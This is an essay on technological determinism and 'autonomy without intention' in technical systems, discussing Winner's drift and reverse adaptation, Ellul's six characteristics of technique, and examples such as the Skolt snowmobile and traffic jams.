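# Technological autonomy without intention: determinism and the agency of technical systems

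## What it means to call technology autonomous

Technological determinism is a family of views which hold that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Some writers go further and call technology "autonomous", meaning that human beings no longer direct it. The word sounds odd because a power grid or a factory has no desires.

A traffic jam is a small example of what these writers have in mind. Suppose a road can carry 2,000 cars an hour and 2,400 drivers arrive between eight and nine in the morning. Each has a purpose, such as a job or a hospital appointment, but by nine o'clock 400 cars are standing in a queue that nobody wanted. If the drivers swapped errands, the queue would be just as long, because its length depends on the width of the road and the number of cars, and hardly at all on why the drivers set out. Much of the argument about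 autonomous technology is over whether far larger things, such as the spread of the car itself or the building of nuclear weapons, resemble that queue.

### Four things called technology

In 1909, Webster's unabridged dictionary defined technology as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961, the definition had broadened to the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of its material culture. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) compared the two entries and concluded that the word had come to cover so much that it meant almost nothing.

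The word "technology" covers at least four different things. An artifact is a physical object that people have made, such as a car. Technique, as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word, is all the methods, in any field, that people choose rationally for their efficiency, so it includes delivery schedules as well as engines. An institution is a lasting organisation with its own rules and offices, such as a carmaker or a roads ministry. A sociotechnical system is artifacts together with the organisations, skills, rules and habits that make them work. The car system, for example, includes cars, roads, driving schools, insurers, filling stations and the custom of living far from work. Langdon Winner makes similar distinctions, but uses "apparatus" for the objects and "network" for people and equipment linked over long distances.

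It matters whether a writer is talking about artifacts or systems. The political theorist George Kateb, whom Winner cites as an opponent, scoffed at the idea that machines would develop wills of their own and make servants of their makers. That is a fair reply to a claim about artifacts, since a parked car does nothing. But the more serious claims are about systems, which include thousands of people, and a system can grow or resist reform without any will besides theirs.

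### Two claims, held hard or soft

People often assert the two claims of technological determinism together, but they are separate. The ancient inventor Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. As Winner tells it, the engine remained a toy and the cart was used to wheel a god on stage in the theatre. The parts of a railway existed, but the society around them changed very little. So someone might believe that inventions follow one another in a fixed order and still doubt that they remake society by themselves.

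Conversely, a technology can shape society a good deal because somebody designed it to. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who wrote a thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called this "technological politics" in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. People build their political aims into things, which then affect how others behave. The standard example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which let cavalry reach a riot quickly.

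Winner states the strongest form of determinism as two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its social patterns, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. Both concern technology's effects on society, so a person could accept them and still think that engineers and governments freely decide what to build. Only the further claim that technology develops by its own logic rules out that freedom.

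The anthropologist Leslie White was one of the few people to openly hold the hard version of technological determinism. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social organisation in the middle and philosophy on top, and thought the technical layer determined the whole. The usual objection, which Winner reports and largely accepts, is that nobody can isolate technology from climate, religion, markets, politics and other factors, or prove that it outweighs them. Technologies also reflect the societies that make them. Japanese tools, for example, differ from Italian tools for roughly the same job. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products open to democratic control.

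Soft determinists accept that other causes matter but hold that technology sets limits or has the deciding influence. The economist Robert Heilbroner tied his version to one period of history, in which people have unleashed technical change but the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary. On that account, determinism is temporary, and stronger agencies could end it.

These ideas are older than the name. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist, and readers have argued since about how literally to take it. Peter Stillman notes that Marx's texts have supported both a hard reading, on which productive forces directly cause a particular set of laws and politics, and a soft one, on which they do so only "in the last instance"; he considers Marx's economic determinism a myth. On Winner's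 intermediate reading, Marx's people act and choose, but they inherit their tools and industries from earlier generations and had no say in them. The English novelist Samuel Butler used Darwin's terms in the essay *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) and then in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a scholar argues that machines reproduce with human help much as clover reproduces with the help of bees, and so could evolve without wanting to. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, who may have originated the term "technological determinism", thought that machine industry altered the minds of the people who worked in it and drove out the habit of explaining events by somebody's purposes.

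### Laws, norms and accidents

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist writers into three groups, which Tom Lamey, in *Tegnologiese determinisme*, summarises as nomological, normative and concerned with unforeseen consequences. The groups give quite different reasons for thinking technology is beyond control.

"Nomological" means "according to laws". On this reading, one state of technology leads to the next, and to a society that fits it, whatever people believe. The order in which energy sources appeared is an example. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. A reactor needs precision steel, large pumps and an electrical industry, and societies built those with coal. However, the example supports only the part of the doctrine about the order of invention. It doesn't show whether a country that can build reactors will build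 them, or what kind of politics it will have if it does.

On the normative reading, the cause is a standard of judgement. People come to treat efficiency or technical success as sufficient reason to go ahead, and they stop asking other questions. Winner quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who explained to a security hearing in 1954 why doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb had faded. He said the 1949 design was so awkward that one could argue against having the weapon at all, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The scientists were applying one standard and ignoring others, not obeying a law of history, and they could have refused to do so. Lamey accordingly matches the normative reading with soft determinism.

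The remaining group of writers stresses that people choose a technology for good reasons but cannot foresee the consequences. Winner takes an example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the north of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips. Herders saw its uses and gave up their dogsleds and skis. They could now do the annual roundup in one operation, so they stopped living alongside the animals through the winter, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised chase strained pregnant females. Machines and repairs cost cash, which many families could raise only by selling stock, until they had to leave herding. A highly egalitarian society soon split into a class of owners and a class of wage labourers and unemployed people. The herders knew why they were buying snowmobiles,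 but none of them had decided to abolish the old way of life.

These readings disagree about whether anyone could predict, even in principle, where technology is going. A well-informed observer could if history has laws, but nobody could if the trouble is unforeseen consequences. Winner recognizes this and suggests that "determinism" may be the wrong label for cases like the snowmobile. The better name is technological drift, meaning change made up of many unintended consequences that nobody foresaw or directs.

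### Autonomy without a will

Autonomy means self-government and is first a political and moral term. Immanuel Kant used it for the will's capacity to follow moral laws that it gives to itself. Its opposite is heteronomy, the rule of the will by external laws, such as the causal laws of nature. Winner applies both terms to technology. To call technology autonomous is to deny that an external law governs it, and the external law we would expect is human will. This use is strange because it applies a word for people's freedom to their tools. Ellul thought that people lose as much autonomy as technique gains.

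The comparison carries over only half of Kant's idea. A Kantian will is free of outside rule and also gives itself a law, while a road network is autonomous only in the negative sense that the wishes of the people involved do not govern the result. That is enough for what can be called autonomy without intention. A process has this kind of autonomy when its outcome would be much the same under many different intentions of the people in it, though the process itself intends nothing.

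Critics have often thought that writers on autonomy meant something more. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Winner, Ellul and the historian Lewis Mumford had attributed agency to an abstraction, and that later scholars who studied the history in detail saw only people making decisions. This is too harsh on Winner. He calls the idea of technology out of control "patently bizarre" on its surface, and he says technical progress seems to propel itself because thousands of scientists and engineers work on it every day.

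Autonomy is easy to confuse with causal power, intention and agency. Causal power is the ability to make a difference to what happens. A speed bump has causal power because it slows cars, but it is not autonomous in any interesting sense, because the council that laid it can dig it up. Intention is having an aim and acting for its sake, as the drivers do. Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely pass on the effects of other causes. Whether agency requires intention, and whether artifacts can have agency, is unsettled. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, calls the question of whether artifacts act pivotal for technology studies.

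Whether a technical system is autonomous does not depend on whether it is an agent. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off to hold a room at 20 degrees is, on a generous definition, a very simple agent, but it has little autonomy because a person can reset it to 18 by turning the dial. A traffic jam has no goals, but it is autonomous in the sense that it forms regardless of what the drivers intend.

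### Varying the intentions

The definition implies a test for autonomy. We hold the equipment, the number of people and their resources fixed, vary what those people want within the range that people in their position might really want, and see how much the outcome changes. If an outcome O depends on intentions I and the rest of the situation S, autonomy is high when O barely changes as I varies and S stays fixed. Autonomy comes in degrees because O can change a little or a lot. A process can be autonomous in this sense without having a mind, because the test measures only how the outcome depends on people's intentions.

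How autonomous the jam is depends on whose intentions vary. A driver who stays at home shortens the queue by only one car, but if one driver in six chose to travel at a quieter hour, there would be no queue. The jam is therefore almost fully autonomous with respect to any single driver, and much less so with respect to the drivers acting together or to a city government that can charge a toll.

The same point bears on an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, to describing people as in the grip of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," Melman wrote, arguing that such talk distracts from the officials who make the decisions. Melman is right wherever a few officials could change the outcome by changing their minds, however helpless everyone else may feel. The case of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, shows why the objection matters.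 Speer partly excused the crimes of the Nazi regime by blaming runaway technology, an excuse that Winner rejects. If Germany had had the same railways, radios and factories but leaders with different aims, the crimes would not have happened. Technology had great causal power because it multiplied what the regime could do, but it had very little autonomy.

The snowmobile is an intermediate case. The herders might have bought the machines for speed, for comfort or to impress the neighbours, but any of these motives would have led to the same fuel bills and frightened reindeer. Yet Pelto found that individual differences affected how people adapted, and concluded that neither a purely technical nor a purely cultural explanation was adequate. An agreement to share machines, or to keep up the winter herding, might have preserved more of the old way of life. Winner uses the case to distinguish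 a choice from an adaptive response. The herders chose the snowmobile, but most of what they did afterwards, such as selling animals to pay for repairs, was a sensible response to conditions that the earlier purchases had created.

Long-run trends are harder to judge. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that history is not just the sum of everyone's efforts, because a social system can partly offset an effort, cancel it, or more than offset it. Dafoe's examples include the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War, and Moore's law, the steady exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Dafoe attributes the persistence of such patterns to military and economic competition. But a smooth curve does not by itself show that intentions made no difference. Nearly everyone in post-war Germany and Japan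 wanted to rebuild, so intentions hardly varied. Chipmakers planned their products around Moore's law, which helped make the forecast come true.

Belief in determinism can work in the same way. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen have written that technology may not drive history, but the fact that influential people think it does "has real consequences". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with this remark. Investors and governments that think a development is inevitable will fund it and make little effort to stop it. A trend is much better evidence of autonomy if it has continued even though people with the means to change it have tried to do so.

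## Ellul: technique as a process that directs itself

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a professor of history and sociology at the University of Bordeaux, claimed that modern technical development as a whole would continue even if people tried to stop or redirect it. In *The Technological Society*, he wrote of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided" (Ellul, 1964). The book attracted little attention when it came out in Paris in 1954 as *La Technique*, but Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World*, recommended it to an American research centre, and an English translation appeared in 1964.

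Ellul's claim is about technique as a whole. Matlack (2014) explains in *Confronting the Technological Society* that people may be able to govern individual technologies even though the general drive to make every activity more efficient has outgrown their control. A country might ban a pesticide, for example, but be unable to stop the search for more productive farming that led to it.

### Technique before and after 1800

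Ellul uses "technique" in two senses. A technique is any operation that follows a set method to reach a particular end, such as striking a flint to get a spark. Technique in general, the subject of the book, is "the totality of methods rationally arrived at" that are as efficient as the current stage of development allows.

In *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Heystee (2023) describes Ellul's view that for most of history, people used techniques in only a few areas of life and custom governed the rest. In his account, people had few ways of doing any one thing and hardly tried to perfect them. Methods spread slowly because most social groups were closed to outsiders. As a result, people could nearly always fit their techniques to the life they wanted to lead.

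Ellul counts magic as a technique, since a magician follows a fixed procedure to get a definite result from the gods. But when a rite for rain failed, nobody could tell whether the rite or the magician was at fault, so magic did not improve. Almost anyone can see that one axe cuts better than another, so material techniques accumulated and outlived the civilisations that invented them.

The Greeks are Ellul's main example of a society that held technique back on purpose. He argues that in their golden age of science they could have developed many practical applications but did not want to. They thought contemplation was the goal of thought, looked down on manual work, which slaves did, and distrusted brute force and excess. This picture is selective, since Archimedes is famous for the war engines he built to defend Syracuse. But the example matters to the argument because it commits Ellul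 to the view that a culture can refuse technique.

That changed in Europe around the end of the eighteenth century, when five conditions came together: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society flexible enough to be reshaped, and a clear intention to apply technique everywhere. Ellul regards this as a coincidence, so he is not a determinist about how modern technique began. His account of its later course comes closest to normative determinism, with efficiency as the standard.

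### The six characteristics

Ellul gives modern technique six characteristics. The first is automatism, which means that calculation leaves people nothing to decide. Suppose a delivery firm can use a road that takes 40 minutes or one that takes 55. Once somebody has timed both, taking the quicker road is no more a choice than 4 being greater than 3. Ellul says the human being becomes "a device for recording effects and results". A manager who preferred the slow road for its view would be making a real choice, but not a technical one by Ellul's definition. People mostly welcome automatism because efficient methods win wars and increase factory output.

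Self-augmentation is the growth of technique out of its own results. It works in steps:

1. A method succeeds, so people use it more widely.
2. Wider use creates difficulties that did not exist before, and also openings, because a method devised for one field often turns out to be useful in others.
3. The difficulties are technical, so people look for technical answers.
4. The answers are new techniques, which succeed and spread in their turn.

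The car, for example, had effects that the first motorists did not have in mind. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, notes that car-making led to advances in mass production, materials science, logistics and precision engineering, and that cars also brought pollution, congestion and sprawl. Congestion required traffic lights, and later computers to coordinate them. Exhaust fumes required catalytic converters, which in turn required unleaded petrol and metals such as platinum.

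Ellul adds that the growth accelerates because each technique tends to create several new problems, which lead to further techniques. For this to happen, each technique must lead to more than one other on average. If the average were below one, the chain would die out. Ellul assumes it is above one, though he grants that particular fields stall. He offers no measurement, and some techniques do end the chain. Smallpox vaccination, for example, wiped out the disease and, with it, most of the need for the vaccine. AI systems that help design their successors would be an unusually short loop of the kind he has in mind.

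Ellul's stronger claim is that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", and that human intervention is incidental. Heystee applies this to AI, saying that image-recognition and language-processing software came from the need to handle the masses of data that earlier techniques had produced, not from financial incentives. This explanation seems incomplete, because companies paid for much of the work in the hope of profit, and a technical problem can be necessary for an invention without being enough to bring it about.

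Monism is the translator's word for *unicité*, the idea that all the separate techniques form one whole, so that nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad. Ellul's example is nuclear energy. He says that research had to pass through the bomb before reaching power stations, because the bomb's technical problems come before those of industrial power. The history does not support this. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and Canada and Japan have run reactors for decades without making a bomb. The American government paid for Fermi's reactor because it wanted a bomb, but that was due to its wartime aims, not a technical necessity.

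The necessary linking of techniques is the way they came to depend on one another. Ellul starts with the machinery of the industrial revolution. Factories produced more goods than existing methods of trade could handle, so they needed new commercial methods. Making and selling the goods drew people into cities, which needed planning and, Ellul says, mass amusement to make city life tolerable. Balancing production against consumption required economic management, and training a technical workforce required schools. Techniques multiply through self-augmentation, and their dependence on one another makes it hard to remove any one of them.

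Universalism has a geographical and a qualitative side. Ships, ports and railways had to meet much the same standards for goods to move efficiently between them, so they came to look alike across the world. Technique also enters activities that seem far removed from it. A novelist may write by hand, but the book reaches readers through techniques of finance, production and distribution. Ellul concludes that technique, once a part of civilisation, has taken it over.

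The last characteristic, autonomy, is the sum of the other five, and Ellul offers little separate proof of it. He says technical progress follows its own internal needs, and economic and political changes follow from it. He sees the move to the cities as more fundamentally an answer to the problem of distributing and consuming what factories made than a result of factory owners' desire for wealth. These explanations don't really conflict, since selling more goods was a problem only because somebody wanted to sell them.

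He also calls technique morally autonomous: "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations." He means that people judge technical matters by technical criteria alone. An engineer who finds that workers cause errors will try to remove them from the process or, if that fails, train them to behave more like the machines, without considering this a moral question.

### A system without feedback

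Ellul returned to the subject in a 1977 book, published in English in 1980. Its translator usually writes "technology" where Ellul means technique. Elwell thinks the book adds detail to the earlier one but few new insights. That seems a little harsh, because the book makes at least one substantive new claim, about feedback.

The earlier book treats technique mainly as a collection of methods that spread and join up, while *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1980) treats it as a system and an environment. Ellul writes that technology tends, "blindly", to replace everything that made up the natural surroundings of human life. Each new element must fit the system before it fits any human need. An electric kettle, for instance, has to match the voltage and the socket, whatever its owner would like. Ellul even calls technology an "organism" that tends towards "closure and self-determination".

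But this organism lacks the feedback that living things have, in which information about a system's results comes back to it and changes what it does. Ellul knew that machines could have feedback. In the 1964 book, he quotes the French writer Pierre de Latil on the automatic pilot, which uses each deviation from its course to correct the course. In the later book, he denies that technology as a whole works this way. When a technique does harm, people seldom change the process responsible. Instead, they add another technique to offset the damage, such as a treatment plant downstream of a factory.

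This is too strong as a general rule. After scientists found that the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to end it, which corrected the problem at its source. Ellul could answer that the correction came from politics, outside the technical system, and that manufacturers then switched to substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Both points are fair, but by making the first he would concede that people outside the system can sometimes steer it.

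Ellul argues in the later book that computers join large technical networks that used to run separately, such as railways, banking and power supply, into a true system. But linking them does not correct the system as a whole. A computer can easily report that trains are late, but reporting that a town has become a worse place to live is much harder. Ellul also expected computers to change how people regard their own decisions. In a passage that the philosopher Nolen Gertz quotes in Commonweal (2023), he writes that the computer exposes anything irrational in a decision and shows that a choice we had considered reasonable was really emotional. He thought the conflict between this "absolute rationality" and the rest of a person would long remain the only philosophical issue.

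Because technique lacks feedback, it directs itself only in a limited sense. A goal-directed system, such as an autopilot, keeps working towards an outcome by changing what it does when circumstances change. On Ellul's account, technology as a whole does not do this, and nobody steers it. "Organism" is therefore a misleading word for it, and "autonomy without intention" better describes what he found.

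### Choice and freedom

In Ellul's bleak picture of ordinary life, a man comes home from a clean, well-organised workplace where he has worked all day under constant pressure on something he does not understand. He has never made a decision that changed anything. Films let him imagine himself a hero for two hours before he goes back to work. Elwell reports that in the later book Ellul calls such entertainment "thoroughly indispensable", because it makes up for dull work, nervous tension and the effort of continually readjusting.

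People in government are hardly freer. Ministers cannot judge technical questions without technical advice, so political decisions start with technicians. Yet Ellul denies that this is a technocracy, or rule by experts, because few technicians want political power. He thinks nobody is in charge. The state itself is becoming an organisation with mainly technical functions and rationalised decision-making.

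Ellul still denied being a fatalist. In the foreword to the American edition, he wrote that things will go as the book describes if people do not pull themselves together. According to Commonweal, he saw three ways out: a nuclear war, an intervention by God, or a general awakening in which people see what their devotion to efficiency has done and begin to want something else. Gertz says the hope of an awakening led Ellul to write. Matlack, in The New Atlantis, calls it superficial to treat him as a prophet of doom, since his other writings contain a message of freedom and hope.

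In *The Technological System*, Ellul criticises Charles Reich, an American law professor who believed that a new consciousness, visible in long hair and bell-bottom trousers, would give people mastery over the machine. Ellul agrees that nothing can happen without consciousness, but denies that a change of consciousness is enough. He also criticises the journalist David Rorvik for the opposite mistake of imagining that technology develops in a void.

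Ellul called it vanity to think of guiding technique, yet he also hoped for an awakening. These views are compatible because technique, as he describes it, is highly autonomous from people's usual aims, but much less so from the standard by which they choose means. People who already put efficiency first will take up much the same methods whether they want money, votes or military victory. If they stopped putting efficiency first, the outcome would be different. This supports Gertz's reply to the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who criticised Ellul for neglecting the human decisions behind technical progress. Gertz argues that Ellul was pessimistic precisely because he saw that human decisions were driving that progress.

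### Who does the acting

Dafoe's complaint that Ellul attributed agency to an abstraction is common and understandable, because Ellul constantly writes of technique demanding, judging and conquering. Heystee replies that this is a manner of writing, and that technique exists only in what people and machines do. Heystee therefore tries to restate the argument with people as the subjects. This works well for most of the six characteristics. For example, "technique chooses the most efficient method" becomes "people who have compared the methods adopt the most efficient one", and no meaning is lost. But Heystee admits that the restatement is hard to sustain for autonomy.

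Ellul describes technique as directing itself, which hides the need to explain why so many people keep preferring efficiency when they dislike where it leads. Competition is one possible explanation, since people who decline an effective method may lose to those who adopt it.

Another comes from Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher who thought that the autonomy of technique rests on a shared social belief. Nikoletos (2024) compares him with Ellul in *Cornelius Castoriadis and Jacques Ellul on the dilemmas of technical autonomy*. Castoriadis called this belief the "imaginary" of the unlimited extension of rational mastery. An imaginary, in his sense, is the set of meanings that a society creates and then takes for granted, in this case the idea that people can and should bring more and more of the world under rational control. Money shows how such a belief can be powerful and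 still depend on people. A banknote keeps its value because everyone expects everyone else to accept it. One person's disbelief doesn't change that, but the note would become worthless if everyone stopped believing in it.

On this view, people made the belief and could replace it together. Castoriadis therefore wanted democratic self-limitation, in which a society openly decides where to stop. Ellul proposed an ethics of "non-power", in which people voluntarily refrain from doing some of what they can do. Castoriadis's remedy is better suited to a shared belief, because changing one takes a collective decision, and private restraint leaves everyone else's expectations unchanged. But Castoriadis also makes technique less autonomous than Ellul said it was.

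Elwell answers that organisations do the acting. He reads Ellul as an heir of the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished four motives for action: habit, values, emotion and the calculated pursuit of goals. Weber thought the last was crowding out the others in modern societies, a process he called rationalisation. Elwell equates technique with rationalisation and divides it into three parts: physical technology, formal organisations such as companies and ministries, and a calculating cast of mind. Each strengthens the others. A new machine needs a larger organisation to run it, the organisation trains its staff to think in terms of targets, and people who think that way look for better machines. Elwell especially emphasises what Ellul called human techniques, such as advertising and propaganda, which organisations use to shape what people want.

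This more concrete version leads Elwell to criticize Ellul for playing down how far governments and businesses drive innovation. The American army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, because it wanted faster ballistic calculations for its artillery in the Second World War. The Department of Defense later built the network from which the internet grew. Elwell also draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's study of early printing. Print shops were businesses with debts and overheads, so they looked for customers and printed advertisements, official documents and seditious pamphlets. Church, state, merchants and scholars all used the press for their own purposes.

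Elwell's example of autonomy has the same difficulty. Social media algorithms adjust themselves to whatever keeps users on the platform, and often end up favouring sensational or extreme material, even if no programmer wants that result. But, as Elwell says, the algorithm is programmed to maximise clicks or time spent. A company that gave it another goal would get a different result. The owners of such a system therefore have a good deal of control over it, even though its users have almost none.

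### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is the ratio of results to resources used, so measuring it requires someone to decide which results and resources count. If the delivery firm's 40-minute road uses six litres of fuel and the 55-minute road uses four, the firm cannot calculate which is more efficient until it decides how to weigh time against fuel. Its earlier choice was automatic only because it had already decided to count nothing but time. Elwell similarly argues that whether an organisation aims for short-term or long-term efficiency can make a large difference to society and the environment.

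Ellul says that the aims of technology were clear enough in the early nineteenth century but have become less clear as the means have multiplied. He argues that even comfort no longer seems to be the aim, since the scientists at Los Alamos had to live in the middle of a desert. But the laboratory had a clear aim, which was to build a bomb, and the comfort of its staff was not part of it. Ellul is more persuasive about what happens when technicians try to supply the missing aims themselves. They look for human needs that they can measure, and leave out whatever they can't treat mathematically. For example, a hospital that measures its work by counting operations is likely to become efficient at operations, whether or not it treats its patients kindly.

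Ellul could have made a better reply, which is that some means are useful for almost any goal. A hospital, an army and an advertising agency have very different goals, but all of them can use cheaper electricity and faster computers. The growth of such general-purpose means may therefore depend very little on which goals people have. Ellul's claim is strongest for these means and much weaker for specialised techniques, such as the guillotine, that serve only particular goals.

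### What would count against him

The objection that no observation could refute Ellul is strong, because he has an answer for most counterexamples. If a field stops advancing, he calls it an exception to a general acceleration. If countries still differ, he calls the differences remnants that technique has not yet erased. He defines technique so that deliberately driving a car into a neighbour is not technique, and so cannot be a bad use of it. Factory workers who say they are satisfied are, in his view, numb. Each of these replies might be right in a particular case, but if Ellul may always use them, his theory does not rule out any observation.

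Elwell believes the theory has predicted the past sixty years well, and points to the growth of large organisations, surveillance and targeted propaganda. These trends fit the theory, but a writer who expects more technique in every field will find confirmation in any new device, and other theories, including those that put profit or state power first, also predict more surveillance. Elwell also reports that yearly citations of *The Technological Society* rose from one in 1964 to 352 in 2020, which is evidence of interest in Ellul but not that he was right.

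Parts of the argument could be proved wrong once we separate them from the definitions. The claim about the bomb concerned the order of discovery, and it was wrong. Self-augmentation implies that solving technical problems usually creates more of them, which historians could check one industry at a time. Moral autonomy implies that a modern society will not knowingly go without an effective technique for long on moral grounds. Ellul thought the Greeks had done that, so he cannot call such a refusal impossible in principle. Strong evidence against him would be a rich country that could use a powerful technique and stood to gain from it, but gave it up for decades.

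## Winner: how people lose control of systems they built

Ellul argued that technology had escaped human control, and Langdon Winner asked why so many sensible people believed this. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the biologist René Dubos and others, who all wrote that technology had in some way got beyond human direction. They knew that engineers build machines and other people decide to buy them. Winner treats their belief as a symptom that must have a cause, even though the belief may describe the underlying problem badly.

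Winner begins with people's expectations that they will understand and control the things they make, and that these things will be neutral, so that any good or harm depends on the user. These expectations hold for a hammer, but not reliably for a telephone network or an air force, which no single person understands or can simply put down. When the expectations fail, people may well say that technology has taken on a life of its own. Winner thinks the expectations are mistaken, and much of the book describes how they fail.

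Winner came to the subject as a student at the University of California, Berkeley. In December 1964, a speaker there told a crowd that they had to put their bodies on the gears of the machine and make it stop. The speaker meant the university, for which Winner also had some affection. Winner was therefore thinking about organisations at least as much as equipment.

Winner borrows heavily from Ellul but breaks Ellul's single process into several mechanisms, any of which may be present or absent in a given case. He also reads Ellul's grander language as a placeholder. "Autonomous technique", he suggests, stands for events in large systems that people experience every day and cannot make sense of, much as a person who doesn't believe in souls may still think that "soul" stands for something about human beings that science has yet to explain.

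### Drift

Technological drift, the build-up of unforeseen consequences that changed the lives of the Skolt herders, results partly from ignorance. Philo Farnsworth, for example, had little idea how his television tube would affect society. But anyone could have predicted that more traffic and machinery would make cities louder, and city governments could have limited the noise before it harmed people's health.

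Winner explains the failure by saying that unintended consequences are "not not intended". The plan for a new product seldom includes precautions against effects other than the intended one. This is partly because people have learned that inventions tend to be useful in ways the inventor never thought of, and they hope for more such uses. They accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones, and call the overall result progress. Winner calls this a "voluntary determinism", because people willingly submit to technological drift as long as nobody asks too early where it is going.

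Drift also weakens the usual democratic remedy. In the standard American theory of pluralism, people with a common interest organise and press the government to protect it. They can do this only if they know their interest is at stake. By the time residents discover a chemical in their water, the manufacturer has a factory, employees and customers, and the residents can do little except ask for compensation. Similarly, children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists began to ask seriously how it affects them.

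Reformers in the 1970s proposed studying the effects of technologies in advance, which they called technology assessment. Winner doubted that more data would help while everyone still assumed that innovation should go ahead. He quotes a National Academy of Sciences report on the subject that disavowed any wish to "curb or restrain" technology. His doubt seems too pessimistic. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to examine the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and opponents have used these studies to delay or change many projects. Early warning does not guarantee control, but it gives people time and evidence that they lose when technology drifts.

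### The technological imperative

A technology also works only if people provide what it needs. Winner calls this the technological imperative, and describes technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is useless without fuel, roads and mechanics. Fuel requires refineries, which require pipelines and chemists. Someone who wants the car to work must supply the means and also, as Winner puts it, the means to the means. Once people have invested in the first few steps, they have a strong reason to go on, since stopping halfway would leave them with nothing.

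Some of these requirements are for resources that nobody previously lacked. There was no shortage of donor hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. Winner takes a larger example from the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution. Textile machinery increased the demand for steam engines, which used coal and iron. Steam made factory towns possible, and their mills and water pipes used more iron. Moving this material required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal while opening new markets for cloth.

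This is close to what Ellul called the necessary linking of techniques. Winner adds that the adjustments may come before the technology. Governments that want to industrialise study countries that have already done so, then begin changing their own societies before the factories exist, for instance by encouraging people to judge one another by their work instead of their family or land.

The imperative also has moral force. Once households depend on electricity, a person who objects to a new power station seems to be objecting to light and heat. But Winner should be more careful here, because a technical requirement can leave open how people meet it. Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts at its busiest hour and can generate only 90. It has to match supply to demand, but it could do so by building a power station, insulating its houses, or charging more at busy times. When officials say that there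 is no alternative, they have often added a preference of their own to a real technical requirement.

### Reverse adaptation

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. This reverses the ordinary picture of tool use, in which people decide what they want and then look for a means. Winner's everyday example is speed reading. Speed and efficiency make sense on an assembly line, but people began to apply them to reading, where they may need a slow pace to think.

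School examinations are a better example. In the 1970s, computers could mark multiple-choice answers cheaply but could not judge essays in the same way, so the American College Board's basic tests did not require writing. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing as a result. Students and teachers changed education to suit the tests that were supposed to measure it. Computers can now assess essays, but schools still have reason to teach whatever earns marks on the test.

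Reverse adaptation matters most in large systems. A car factory that needs thousands of parts cannot run if the steel comes late or customers suddenly want something else. Its managers have invested so much that they try to control whatever the factory depends on. They begin with supplies, but the same reasoning applies to customers, regulators and finally the purpose of the enterprise. Winner often writes as if the system did this, though he says plainly that the system includes people who think and act.

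Drawing on Galbraith, Winner describes several ways managers can control a market. They can buy a supplier, so that a price once open to bargaining becomes an internal transfer. They can use their company's size to set prices for smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities years ahead. Each method makes planning easier but makes it harder for the company to learn from the market that it is making the wrong thing.

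Regulators are another source of uncertainty. Winner points to the railways, oil companies, food and drug producers and utilities that came to dominate the agencies meant to supervise them. Public bodies do this too, and one of his best examples is the Army Corps of Engineers, which he says could practically write its own instructions.

The third target is the mission. After NASA achieved its best-known goal of landing astronauts on the Moon, its leaders proposed a space shuttle, planetary missions and other projects. According to Winner, the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up such a capable team. The same reasoning helped aircraft makers. The country might not need a new bomber, but the manufacturer needed the contract and its home city needed the manufacturer, so politicians decided that the country needed the bomber.

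People who run large systems can also encourage the needs they serve, or announce a crisis that only expansion will solve. In the 1970s, American power companies warned of an energy shortage while advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity. Winner calls this double reverse adaptation. He argues that the resulting wants can't serve as an independent check on a company that spent money creating them. He does not call these wants false, because a person who wants an automatic garage door really wants one.

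These examples show that organisations try to choose their own ends, but not that they usually succeed. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. Winner also listed the American supersonic airliner, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. He suggested that researchers might test the theory by calculating how much of the federal budget reflects reverse adaptation and how much reflects goals that the public set independently, but he did not attempt this himself.

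### Would different rulers have done otherwise?

A Marxist could accept all these examples as evidence of the owners' power. Winner replies that people of any class or ideology who took charge of the same systems would have to do roughly the same things. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes him asking whether the requirements of technology prevail "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power". This is very close to asking whether a process has autonomy without intention.

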